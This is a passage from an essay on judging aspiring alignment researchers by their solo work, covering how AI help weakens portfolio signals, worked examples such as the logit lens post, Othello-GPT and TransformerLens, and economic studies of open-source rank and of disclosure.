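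Suppose one person had run this experiment at home and submitted the record under their own name. Most of the ideas would have come from other contestants and most of the labour from AI. The person would have supplied the instructions, the chips and some well-timed corrections. That may take skill, but most readers would infer a different skill from a record-breaking optimizer. The acknowledgements might not mention the agents, and the version history could list every change under the person's name.

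Using an AI system to assign credit is also risky. When Prime Intellect asked for a comparison, Claude Code reported that Codex had never repeated its results with different random seeds during one phase of the experiment. Codex had done so, but Claude Code missed the files because they followed a different naming pattern.

Other results suggest that agents' contributions are still modest but growing. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, used an AI search to cut about 2.5 seconds from the August 2025 record of 175.2 seconds. In METR's July tests, the two best models found genuine speedups of 1% to 1.5%, about as much as one or two human contributions. The competition's maintainer thought about 70% of their ideas were worth adopting but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". In June, Wang (2026) had pointed to a larger gain by an AI system from the company Recursive,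 which cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. Stronger models have come out since these experiments, so agents may already depend less on human ideas than Prime Intellect's agents did.

### What AI help does to a signal

In an example with invented figures, 20 of 100 candidates are strong, and all 100 have time to attempt a replication.

| | Strong candidates who succeed | Weak candidates who succeed | Chance that someone who succeeds is strong | Chance that someone who fails is strong |
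|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without AI | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| With AI | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |

Without AI, 12 strong and 8 weak candidates produce a working replication, so seeing one raises the chance that its author is strong from 20% to 60% (12/20). With AI, 18 strong and 48 weak candidates produce one, and the chance rises only to 27% (18/66). A working replication is now much weaker evidence because AI helped weak candidates more than strong ones. It multiplies the odds that its author is strong by 1.5, down from 6. The judge also has 66 replications to read instead of 20.

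The chance that someone who fails is strong drops from 10% to 6%, which makes failure slightly stronger evidence against them. But this helps little in choosing among the 66 people who succeeded.

A conversation can recover much of the evidence that the replication no longer provides. Suppose that 80% of the strong candidates who succeeded with AI can explain what went wrong along the way, compared with 20% of the weak ones. About 14 strong candidates and 10 weak ones would then pass both tests, so each has a 60% chance of being strong, as before. In this example, the replication and the conversation together are as informative as the replication alone used to be, but the judge has to hold 66 conversations.

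Something similar has happened to job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal with each bid. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before such models became widespread, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored than average improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After the models became widespread, tailoring no longer predicted successful completion among the people hired.

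Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a model of an extreme case, so they don't measure actual changes in hiring.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) looked at the same platform before and after it introduced an AI tool for writing proposals in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which were which. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, and the correlation between those scores and replies rose by 22%. If people judging alignment researchers react in the same way, newcomers, who were supposed to be able to get in through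 solo work, will suffer most.

The loss of information may be smaller for research than for proposals, because a proposal takes minutes to write, while a replication may take weeks and other people can rerun it. The loss depends on whether AI helps weak candidates more than strong ones. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports experiments in which language models improved the letters of weaker applicants most. These applicants didn't get more interviews as a result, because the gains were mostly in standard passages that recruiters cared less about. Someone judging research posts could likewise give less weight to fluent introductions, which AI writes easily.

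### How employers have responded

Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells candidates to write the first draft of an application themselves and then use Claude, the company's AI model, to refine it. They may also use it to prepare for interviews, but not during live interviews or take-home tests unless the company says so. They may not use it to invent experience.

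One team makes an exception for its take-home test and lets candidates use AI, as they would at work. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes the test, in which candidates for performance engineering jobs speed up a program on a simulated chip. More than 1,000 people have taken it. The original version worked well, and several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees with little other work to show. Then Claude Opus 4 did better than almost every candidate within the time limit. Hume made the test harder, and a few months later Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score.

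Hume didn't want to ban AI, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce. Asking candidates to beat Claude by a wide margin was also a problem, because people spend about half of a two-hour test understanding the task and might do best by just watching Claude work. The third version uses odd programming puzzles with a tiny instruction set, of a kind Claude probably hadn't seen often. Early scores correlated well with the quality of candidates' past work, but the test no longer resembles the job. Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* reports the same problem at a smaller company, where Opus 4.5 almost completely solved a new take-home challenge at the first attempt.

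Solo work done at home has even fewer controls than these tests. There is no time limit, nobody checks which tools the author used, and a judge can't redesign an old blog post the way they could redesign a test. A judge therefore can't assume that a portfolio shows unaided skill, though this doesn't settle whether a supervised work test is better evidence.

### What still distinguishes people

Many researchers would reply that a judge doesn't need to measure unaided skill. Neel Nanda argues in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin that language models can greatly speed up how junior researchers learn and do research. Refusing to use them would be an odd way to demonstrate ability. Farquhar and Shah want engineers who are productive with strong coding agents. On this view, AI has made some skills easy to come by, and a judge should look at the ones that are still scarce, especially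 choosing problems and checking results.

The speedrun partly supports this. One of METR's interviewees said "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Prime Intellect found that its agents sometimes tried a new optimizer without first adjusting the learning rate, which controls how large each training update is. A good method can look bad at the wrong learning rate, and staff suspected that the agents had abandoned some promising directions too early. The agents also kept adding components and rarely tested whether the old ones still helped. When Prime Intellect had Claude Code remove the harmful ones, its record improved by about 20 steps. A person who asks, without prompting, for old components to be tested shows judgement that the agents lacked.

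Hume says performance engineers at Anthropic now spend their time on difficult debugging, system design, and working out how to verify that their systems are correct. Elicit has found that candidates vary visibly in their ability to review AI-written code. Interconnects' *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs* argues that early-career people in research too often contribute to many projects before they have shown depth in one. It advises them to explain why a new idea improves a model, not just report that it does.

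This is a good argument for changing what a judge looks for, but it doesn't remove the problem of hidden help. A mentor can suggest a good question over lunch, and nothing in the code will show it. Hume also found that later Claude models could solve problem-solving interview questions written to be too hard for an earlier one, and later models may also acquire good judgement about research. Checking is probably the safer of the two to rely on for now, since a judge can test it directly by raising a plausible objection to the author's own result and seeing whether they know which experiment would settle it.

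## What posts, small papers, replications and software each show

Once a judge knows which parts of a piece of work are the author's own, they have to decide what those parts are evidence of. *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (Nanda, 2025) can help with this, though it was written for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the part of alignment research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. It sorts the skills the field needs by how long people have to wait to find out whether they did well.

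Someone who writes, runs or debugs an experiment usually gets feedback within minutes or hours. Feedback on understanding the field's concepts, exploring without getting stuck and writing up results takes days. It takes weeks to learn whether the last experiment was the right one to run or whether dropping a project was wise, and months to learn whether an idea was good. Nanda calls having good ideas the core of "research taste" and tells beginners not to worry about it at first. They can get a question from a mentor or extend someone else's paper.

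A judge can use the same sorting to estimate how much evidence to expect of each skill. A month-long project might involve hundreds of small coding decisions, a few dozen decisions about what to run next, and one choice of question. Its code and write-up therefore contain many examples of the fast skills but only one of the slowest, choosing a question. Luck or a friend's suggestion may explain one good question, but is much less likely to explain four over three years.

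AI helps most with the fast skills. Nanda found one intake of his MATS fellows strikingly better than the intake six months earlier, and attributed a good part of the difference to better language models for coding. Working code is therefore weaker evidence of a researcher's skill than it used to be, and most portfolios are still too small to show much about taste.

### What hiring managers look for

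Nanda calls good public work a researcher's best credential, whether the researcher is in a prestigious PhD programme or unknown. He says a hiring manager has little information and every applicant wants to look like a perfect fit, so the manager needs evidence that is hard to fake. A record of finishing whole projects is the best evidence of research skill. If that record is good enough, the manager may only have to use interviews to check for warning signs and confirm that the person can write code and run experiments.

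Nanda also looks for taste, the ability to design experiments, an understanding of the field, productivity, engineering skill and scepticism, especially about one's own results. Productivity and conscientiousness are very hard to test in an interview, so a public record is particularly useful for judging them. He finds most references useless unless they come from people he trusts, because referees exaggerate so much.

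A portfolio is most likely to mislead about engineering skill. Nanda writes that weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team at Google DeepMind turns down researchers who otherwise seem promising. Labs need people who can find their way around a large, complex codebase that hundreds of colleagues are also changing. Someone can do excellent interpretability research for years in short notebooks (documents that mix code, charts and notes) without having to do that.

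This is one person's opinion about one field, and his career makes him likely to think well of independent work. He has no PhD and says he would probably have been less successful if he had tried to get one. In an 80,000 Hours interview, he credited his success mostly to luck, including entering a tiny field just as it started to grow. The guide also gives no figures comparing how people with and without good public work turned out. The MATS selection data give him only limited support, because they don't separate solo papers from joint ones.

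### A post about the guesses inside GPT-2

Posts range from opinion pieces to reports of experiments, and the most useful ones for judging a researcher contain something the author noticed first. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist wrote a good example.

In the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each token of text becomes a list of 1,600 numbers. Each of the model's 48 layers changes the list a little. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens that could come next. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried the same multiplication on the lists from the middle of the model:

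scores after layer ℓ = (list of numbers after layer ℓ) × (matrix that GPT-2 applies after its last layer)

The middle layers often produced readable guesses, though OpenAI had not trained them to. Early layers tended to give nonsense or a word of roughly the right kind. The model usually had a decent guess somewhere in the middle, and later layers refined it. After the words "model with 175", for instance, it first favoured "million" and then a comma, when the right answer was "billion". nostalgebraist named this method the logit lens.

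The calculation takes only a few lines of code, so the post is weak evidence of engineering skill, but it is much better evidence of scepticism. nostalgebraist points out that the method could have failed. A model could rotate its list of numbers arbitrarily at every layer and still compute the same answers, but the lens would show gibberish. The post also includes an example that didn't fit the author's account. The model seemed to discard its input almost immediately, yet it could still copy the rare word "plasma" from the previous sentence.

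Commenters then found a weakness in the claim about discarded input. nostalgebraist had compared each layer's guesses with the final ones using the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. One reader, Gurkenglas, objected that it isn't a true distance and, together with another reader, algon33, suggested comparing each layer with the input instead. When nostalgebraist did so, the sudden jump after the first layer was still there but far smaller, and the model preserved "plasma" very well. nostalgebraist added the new charts to the post and credited both readers.

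A judge can learn a lot from the comments under a post, where objections and the author's replies are often both still visible. The best replies involve another experiment or an admission that the critic was right. Most papers reach the reader after the authors have dealt with objections, so it is hard to tell who noticed a problem and how the authors reacted.

The post has lasted well. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) builds on it but finds the original method unreliable on models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. One possible reason is that different layers represent the same thing differently, which is close to the failure nostalgebraist had described. In May 2021, nostalgebraist had already tried the lens on GPT-Neo and tested a variant that made some models much easier to read. Bau Lab, a university research group, teaches the method in its course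 material and credits "an anonymous blog post". Forum authors were still linking to the post in July 2026.

Someone judging nostalgebraist in 2020 would have known none of this. They could have seen that the observation seemed new, that anyone could repeat it in the accompanying notebook, and that the author had looked for cases where it didn't hold. That would have justified a high opinion of the author's curiosity and care. But neither this evidence nor the method's later success shows whether the author could spend a year on one problem or maintain a large piece of software.

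Readers of posts often mistake conviction for research taste. Nanda warns that new researchers tend to become confident in a research direction well before they learn to recognise bad ones. A long post in favour of a grand research plan, with no experiment or falsifiable prediction, is mainly evidence that its author can argue. A later report from the same person that they tried the plan for a month and it didn't work would be better evidence of judgement.

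### A one-author paper about a board game

A small paper usually takes longer than a post, so it can show more about how someone chooses a question and carries a project through. A well-known example is Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), which studies the board game Hex. Jones was worried that the largest machine learning experiments had become too expensive for almost everyone. Researchers could already use scaling laws to predict a large model's performance from a series of small ones. Jones asked whether they could also predict performance on a large problem from small versions of it.

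In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. The game suited this question because the experimenter can make it harder just by enlarging the board. Its rules are also simple enough to run very quickly on a graphics card, whereas chess has special cases such as castling that make bugs more likely. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, which gave Jones a fixed standard of comparison.

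Jones wrote a fast version of AlphaZero, a method that learns a game by playing against itself, and trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had the snapshots play about 700 million matches. Training took about 500 hours of computing on rented consumer graphics cards, and the matches took another 100 hours on two cards of his own.

For models between random and perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 points of Elo, the rating system used in chess. Each increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the predictions improved quickly as he added more board sizes.

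A judge should look at how these choices fit together. Jones couldn't afford to study the largest models, so he picked a question he could answer with small ones and a game where he could measure the answer properly. Both choices show slow skills in Nanda's sense, and a reader can see them without knowing much about Hex. He also finished the project, producing a working system, a full set of experiments, and public code, models and data.

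Small papers also let a reader check whether the author claims too much. Jones noticed that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. He compared this to a simple game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws has a 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds, chance of winning. He suggested that Hex might work similarly, with players drawing on a pool of strategies, but wrote that for now the similarity in win rates could only be considered a coincidence.

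The Elo formula shows that this caution was sensible. A player with a rating advantage of d wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

At 500 points for each tenfold increase, doubling the compute adds about 150 points, which gives a 70% chance of winning, close to the two thirds from the game of random numbers. With ten times the compute, the formula gives about 95% and the game gives 10/11, or 91%, so the comparison is good but not exact. A reader will learn more about an author's care from a few checks like this than from the abstract alone.

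Some ideas in a single-author paper may come from other people, which is easy to miss. Besides its main result, "Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games" reports that compute spent on training can replace compute spent during play. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player needed only about a fifteenth as much search during the game. In footnotes, Jones credits Jared Kaplan with suggesting this experiment and Paul Christiano with pointing out the game of random numbers. The acknowledgements name a funder, Survival & Flourishing, and 17 advisers, including Kaplan and Christiano.

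Studying this trade-off looks especially far-sighted now that the leading language models spend extra compute on reasoning before they answer. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) calls the trade-off an interesting result, and also describes work by Neumann and Gros that found similar scaling with compute in Connect Four and Pentago. Jones deserves credit for building a set-up that could answer Kaplan's question with little extra work, and for saying whose question it was. But the result isn't proof of Jones's taste in research questions, because this one came from Kaplan.

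Jones joined Anthropic later in 2021. Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, already knew the work and had discussed it with him, so the hire doesn't prove that a good solo paper can get an unknown researcher hired. The paper probably helped, and the conversations may have too. An outsider who published an equally good paper without those advisers might have had a harder time.

### A weekend with Othello-GPT

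A replication can show a lot about how a researcher handles evidence, but little about whether they can come up with a research question, because the question is someone else's. Nanda's follow-up to a paper on the board game Othello is a useful example because he also published an account of how he did it.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to predict legal moves in Othello, giving it only lists of moves. To test whether the model internally represented the positions of the pieces, they trained probes, small programs that try to read a particular fact from a model's internal numbers. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of those numbers, got the contents of a square wrong 20.4% of the time, compared with 1.7% for a slightly more complex, non-linear probe. When the researchers used the non-linear probe to change the model's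 internal record of the board, its moves changed to match.

The result suggested that the model stored the board in a non-linear form, which would have been a problem for the many interpretability methods that assume models store facts linearly. Nanda (2023), in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, suspected that the probe was doing some of the computation itself. He looked inside the model and found a neuron that responded to one pattern of black and white pieces on odd moves and to the opposite pattern on even moves. This led him to discover that the model was recording whether each piece belonged to the player about to move, while the original probes had been looking for black and white.

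A little algebra shows why this defeats a linear probe. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. Then

colour of the piece = m × t

where +1 means black and −1 means white. A probe that reads m gets the colour right on every black turn and wrong on every white turn. No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, but a non-linear probe can learn to multiply them. When Nanda trained linear probes on black's and white's turns separately, they worked almost perfectly. He could also change the model's moves by flipping a single direction in its internal numbers.

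Li and colleagues' measurements were sound, but the natural interpretation of them was wrong. Nanda later learned that the researcher Chris Olah had predicted a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, had expected a non-linear one. This disagreement among experts makes the result more impressive than a correction everyone could see coming.

Nanda reports that the main results took about 20 hours over two and a half days, and that the write-up took far longer. He spent about four of those hours on charts. He had never trained a probe before, but he had a lot of experience in interpretability and was using his own software. He says the project would have been impossible without the model, data and code that Li had published, and he thinks he also got rather lucky.

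The 20 hours are a poor standard for other people, because Nanda had already spent years on the skills and tools that made a weekend enough. A newcomer who needs three weeks for a similar project may be just as able. Self-reported hours are also easy to understate, and they usually cover only the project that worked. Nanda says in a comment on his guide that many people who are completely new to the field spend a weekend on a small project for their MATS application. A judge should compare newcomers with each other.

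His account of the process is more useful to a judge than the number of hours. He describes attention patterns he stared at without result, a test he gave up on because it seemed too hard to set up, and a detour into neurons unrelated to his question. When he had the idea about turns, he felt he ought to check more neurons first, but he decided to train the probe straight away because the idea would matter a lot if it were true and he was already late for work. Finished papers rarely include decisions like these, so a research log is one of the few places where a judge can see how somebody sets priorities.

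Later work supported the main finding. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) turned it into a full paper, co-written with one of the original authors. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), from a separate group, also reports linear representations and finds that changing them in certain layers changes the model's moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024), which came out of Nanda's MATS stream, reported that the model seems to compute the board state using many separate rules, each covering a small area.

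Other people still repeat the experiment. As a personal project, alfredclwong (*othello gpt 0*, 2025) replicated both the original paper and Nanda's follow-up with a newly trained 6-million-parameter model, which predicted legal moves on a smaller 6×6 board with 99.97% accuracy. alfredclwong (*othello gpt 1*, 2025) then spent 16 hours over two days looking for more linear features and used them to study part of the model that Nanda had struggled to interpret.

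The replication shows that the author can build and train a model and get known methods to work. The extension shows more, because nobody had already published the answer. How good the choice of topic was depends on the date. By 2025, Nanda no longer recommended studying small models trained on artificial tasks, because he doubted that further findings would carry over to real ones. Othello was a promising topic in 2023, but choosing it today would suggest that the author either was practising or hadn't kept up. The author may give the reason in the write-up.

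### Why a failed replication can be stronger evidence

It is hard to judge a researcher's ability from a successful replication. They can stop debugging once their result matches the published one, and if the original code is public, they may need to do little more than run it. If their result differs from the paper's, they have to work out whether they made a mistake, which is usually the reason.

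If 100 strong and 100 weak researchers try to replicate the same paper with AI help, and 90% of the strong and 60% of the weak succeed, as in the earlier example, then 10 strong researchers and 40 weak ones fail. A failure alone therefore divides the odds that someone is strong by four. But if five of the strong researchers who failed, and only one of the weak ones, can show exactly what makes the original result appear and disappear, an explained failure multiplies the odds by five, compared with 1.5 for a success. These figures are invented, but explaining a failure seems much harder than either failing or succeeding.

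Nanda's guide gives another example of a correction that needed only a simple test. A paper on making models forget dangerous knowledge claimed that its method worked by finding a meaningful direction in the model's internal numbers. Later researchers found that a random direction worked just as well, as long as it was large enough to disrupt the model. The test took little computing power, but somebody had to think of trying a random direction.

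A judge can look for the same habit in any replication. Good signs include a check that the code gives the right answer on an easy case, a comparison with a random or very simple method, and a report of a result the author expected but didn't get. Nanda says he often thinks well of people who publish careful negative results, and poorly of those who make their results look better than they are.

A judge can't expect every replication to produce a correction, because the original paper may be right, and the person replicating it can't know that in advance. Someone who has correctly replicated three sound papers shouldn't be rated below someone who happened to choose a flawed one. Rewarding corrections too heavily would also tempt people to announce failed replications before checking for their own bugs. If the original authors have replied, the judge should read the reply before deciding who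 was right.

### TransformerLens and the people who maintained it

Of all solo work, software gives the best evidence of the engineering skill that Nanda's team often finds missing, but only if other people use it and it has to keep working. When one person writes a tool for a single experiment, taking many shortcuts is acceptable and often the right choice.

TransformerLens is an interpretability library that lets researchers record a language model's internal numbers as it processes text, or replace some of them and see how the output changes. Nanda wrote the first version in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, because he found the public tools frustrating. He based much of the design on Garcon, a tool that Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built inside Anthropic. The library therefore shows how a former employer's ideas can reach an independent project without anyone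 copying its code.

Nanda wanted the library to make exploratory research easier, and he relied on it for his Othello project. Joseph Bloom later took over maintaining it, followed by Bryce Meyer. In September 2025, Nanda's guide recommended it for models of up to 9 billion parameters. A third version, then in testing, worked well with larger models and was far more flexible.

Someone judging Nanda should therefore look at the early versions and how much of their design is still in use, while for Bloom or Meyer they should start from the point where each took over. People often wrongly credit a library's founder with everything it can do today and give its maintainers almost no credit. Good maintenance is easy to overlook because it leaves users with little to complain about.

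A contributor record has three parts worth reading. The first is the commit history, which shows who changed the code. As with the NanoGPT speedrun, the number and size of the changes are poor guides to the work behind them, so it is better to read one difficult change closely. A judge might choose a change to a function that many other parts of the library depend on, and check whether the author kept existing users' code working, explained the reason for the change and added tests.

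Tests matter even more in an interpretability library than in most software because errors are easier to miss. If the library returns numbers from the wrong layer without an error message, a researcher may publish a finding about a model that is really the result of a bug. A contributor who spends a week checking that the library's version of a model gives the same outputs as the original may have done more for the field than one who adds five features.

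The second part is code review, where contributors comment on each other's changes before anyone adds them to the library. Reviews show whether a person can find a flaw in code they didn't write, explain it clearly and tell a serious problem from a matter of taste. They are some of the only public evidence of how someone works with colleagues, since posts and single-author papers offer almost none. Rejected changes are especially informative, because a maintainer who turns down a popular feature that would make the library unreliable has to give reasons, and a judge can see how the contributor responded.

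The third part is how a maintainer answers users, who typically have an error message and only a vague idea of what they were doing. A good maintainer reproduces the problem, finds out whether the fault is in the library or the user's code, and improves the documentation so that the next person doesn't have to ask. Ten answers take about half an hour to read. They are also a reasonable test of conscientiousness, since few people answer strangers' questions for two years just to impress an employer.

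It can be possible to tell who did what even when a project has many contributors. Chełkowski, Gloor and Jemielniak (2016), in *Inequalities in Open Source Software Development*, studied the code changes in 263 of the Apache Software Foundation's projects, nearly all of them. They concluded that open-source development relies mostly on people working alone, despite its reputation for collaboration. If alignment libraries are similar, one person will often have written most of the part a judge is assessing.

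Software still gives little evidence of whether someone can do research. Deciding what to build takes a kind of taste, because the author has to guess which experiments other people will want to run. But a maintainer may never have had to form a hypothesis or give one up. That may not matter to a lab that needs research engineers, but it should matter to a funder backing an independent research programme.

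### What employers read and what they pay for

Reading changes, reviews and answers takes time, and many employers don't do it. Marlow and Dabbish interviewed employers about how they used candidates' profiles on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. According to a summary by Kuttal and colleagues (2021), the employers mostly looked at whatever was easy to assess. In most cases they considered only the amount of activity and didn't open the contributions or the discussions around them, even though they had said that a person's style of interaction mattered.

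The interviews show how some employers behaved, but not how common that behaviour is. The finding is plausible, because a manager with 200 applicants can't spend an hour on each. But the amount of activity is a bad substitute for examining the work. It favours people who make many small changes and people with free evenings, and AI agents can now produce as much activity as anyone wants.

Research on programmers' pay suggests a better shortcut. In *Economic Incentives for Participating in Open Source Software Projects*, Hann, Roberts and colleagues (2002) studied volunteers at Apache, whose web server then ran most of the world's websites. Apache had five ranks: developer, committer, member, project management committee member and board member. Volunteers moved up by invitation, after other members had seen their work over a long period. A committer could change the code directly, while a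 developer had to go through someone else.

The researchers identified 1,348 contributors to three Apache projects and reached 1,115 of them by email, and 325 answered a survey about their jobs and backgrounds. The researchers excluded anyone who had earned their income outside the United States or wouldn't report it, which left 137 people. They compared these people's wages in 2000 with their number of contributions and their rank.

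Apache volunteers with a higher rank earned more, by a statistically significant amount, but those who had made more contributions did not. If employers had been paying for skills that volunteers learned at Apache, more contributions should have meant higher pay. Hann and colleagues conclude that employers treated rank as a sign of abilities they couldn't easily see, such as understanding a problem deeply or persuading others to accept a design.

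The sample was small for such a conclusion. Of the 137 people, 93 had started contributing in 2000 or later and had no rank, so the evidence about ranks came from at most 44 people. The survey may also have attracted people who were proud of their work at Apache.

A later, stronger study, *All Are Not Equal* (Hann, Roberts and Slaughter, 2013), followed contributors to three Apache projects for six years and accounted for individual characteristics and other influences on pay. Higher ranks were associated with wages up to 18% higher. Volunteers who managed Apache projects earned a further premium if their paid job was also in IT management.

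Promotion at Apache may not have caused the 18% difference in pay, since good programmers may have earned both the rank and the pay. This hardly matters to a judge, because a sign of ability is useful even if it doesn't cause anything. A more serious problem is that wages measure what employers believe about people. If the title itself impressed employers, rank would go with higher pay even if it were unrelated to ability. The studies therefore show that employers valued the rank, but only suggest that rank is a sign of ability.

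Still, rank should be more informative than a count of contributions, because the people who awarded it had read the code, argued about it and dealt with the consequences when it broke. A hiring manager can't repeat that work in an afternoon, but can make use of it. In a library such as TransformerLens, the closest equivalent is the right to approve other people's changes, or the previous maintainer's decision to hand over the project. A judge can ask that maintainer why they chose this person and what they would still want to check. The answer matters more than the title, because small projects may give such rights to whoever has time.

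The extra pay for project managers is also a reason to match the evidence to the job. Maintaining a library is close to a research engineer's work, while writing a small paper is closer to the work of someone who will choose their own questions. The table compares the four kinds of output.

| Kind of output | Skills it shows best | Skills it mostly hides | Best check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | Noticing something new, explaining it, responding to criticism | Engineering, staying with a long project | Read the replies to objections, and ask where the claim fails |
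| Small paper | Choosing a question, designing experiments, finishing | Teamwork, handling a large codebase | Ask who suggested each main result |
| Replication | Coding, debugging, scepticism | Finding new questions | Ask how the author ruled out a bug |
| Software | Engineering, reliability, working with others | Forming and testing hypotheses | Read one difficult change and the discussion around it |

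## Allowing for spare time, permission to publish and missing work

Posts, small papers, replications and software all take time, and some researchers have much more free time than others. If two equally able people each need about 100 hours to finish a piece of solo work, the one with 20 free hours a week will finish ten pieces in 50 weeks, while the one with a full-time job, small children and four free hours a week will finish two. A judge who counts pieces will conclude that the person with more free time is five times as productive.

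Most judges know not to count. They read each person's best piece instead, which seems fairer but also rewards spare time.

### Why the best piece favours people with more time

The quality of anyone's work varies from piece to piece, and more attempts give more chances of a lucky one. If quality follows a normal distribution, a person's best piece will on average be this far above their usual standard:

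| Number of pieces | Best piece, in standard deviations above the author's average |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |

If one researcher has ten pieces and an equally good one has two, the best of the ten will on average be almost one standard deviation better than the best of the two. The researcher with ten will have written the best of all twelve pieces 83% of the time (10/12).

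Bonhomme's figures for economists' solo articles suggest how serious this is. The standard deviation of noise is about 1.4 times that of ability. If both are normally distributed, the best of ten articles by an economist of average ability would typically be as good as the best of two by an economist abler than 92% of the field. Forum posts may vary even more, since nobody has to approve them first.

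Asking everyone for their two best pieces still favors people who have written more. The best two of ten pieces will average 1.27 standard deviations above the author's usual quality, while the best two of two will average exactly that quality. It is better for the judge to pick the pieces, for example the two most recent or two at random, since a typical piece doesn't get better just because its author has written more. The judge will still know less about someone who has written only two pieces, which is a reason to be less certain about them but not to rate them lower.

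Typical pieces can mislead too, because failed projects tend to disappear. A judge can ask how many projects the person started in the same period and what happened to the others. A funder hoping for one exceptional result may still care most about the best piece, but should compare it with the best result that luck alone would produce from that many attempts.

Dividing output by hours would treat the two researchers equally, since each finished one piece per 100 hours. But few people record their hours, and people disagree about what to include. Nanda's figure of 20 hours on Othello, for example, left out years of practice. Applicants who know that a judge divides by hours also have a reason to report fewer, since halving the reported hours doubles their apparent rate of work.

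Even an accurate count of hours would understate what the busier person can do. Someone who works for an hour on four separate evenings may spend much of each hour remembering where they left off, and a grant that let them work full time would remove that problem.

Rough information about how much spare time someone had is more reliable than a detailed estimate. A CV usually shows whether they were on a funded research placement, between jobs or in full-time work when they did a project, so a judge can compare people in similar positions. Employers should let applicants decide whether to mention children or illness, because asking can itself lead to unfair treatment.

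The judge should also expect gaps. A researcher who averages two finished pieces a year, completed at random times, has a 14% chance of finishing none in a given year. For someone who averages ten, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. An empty year is therefore weak evidence against the researcher who averages two, but quite strong evidence that something changed for the one who averages ten.

### When to think the worst of someone who publishes nothing

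Economists have a well-known argument for assuming the worst about people who reveal nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller can be vague or say nothing, but can't lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty, so the seller does best to state the true number.

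Smith gives a similar example about students in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, where grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0 and at first only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. The rest then average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 would rather reveal their grades than have people assume they are at 2.9. Once they do, the remaining students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 have the same reason to reveal theirs. This continues until only the students at the very bottom have nothing to gain from revealing their grades.

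This reasoning doesn't let a judge assume that a good alignment researcher would always publish something, or safely reject anyone who hasn't. Milgrom (1981) explains in *Good News and Bad News* that such "extreme skepticism" works only if communicating takes no effort or money and the person deciding can detect that somebody is withholding information. Neither is true here. Solo work can take hundreds of hours, and a judge can't easily tell a researcher who has hidden bad projects from one who has had no spare time.

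Smith's slides also cover what happens when disclosure is costly. Let ability run evenly from 0 to 100, and let publishing cost a researcher as much as losing c points of a judge's rating. People publish only if their ability is at least some threshold T, where

T − c = average ability of everyone below T

The average below T is T/2, so T = 2c. If c is 10, everyone below 20 stays silent, and the silent people average 10. Raising c to 40 moves the cutoff to 80 and the silent average to 40. If c is 50 or more, nobody publishes, and the judge learns nothing from silence.

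The problem gets worse if the judge can't tell who is busy. Suppose the effort of publishing offsets 10 rating points for half the researchers and 40 for the busier half. The same reasoning then gives every silent person a rating of about 29. A busy researcher with an ability of 60 will stay silent, because publishing would be worth only 60 − 40, or 20. A researcher with more free time and an ability of 45 will publish and be rated 45. The judge therefore ranks the less able researcher higher, despite reasoning correctly from the available information. If the judge knew who was busy, silence would count much less against busy people than against the rest.

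Some people can't publish at all. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers keep quiet about information that wouldn't affect the company's future earnings. In Smith's account of the resulting model, some managers have nothing to report and can't prove it. Investors can't tell them from managers with bad news, so they can't assume the worst about everyone who is silent. Researchers bound by confidentiality are in a similar position, except that they may have excellent work they aren't allowed to show.

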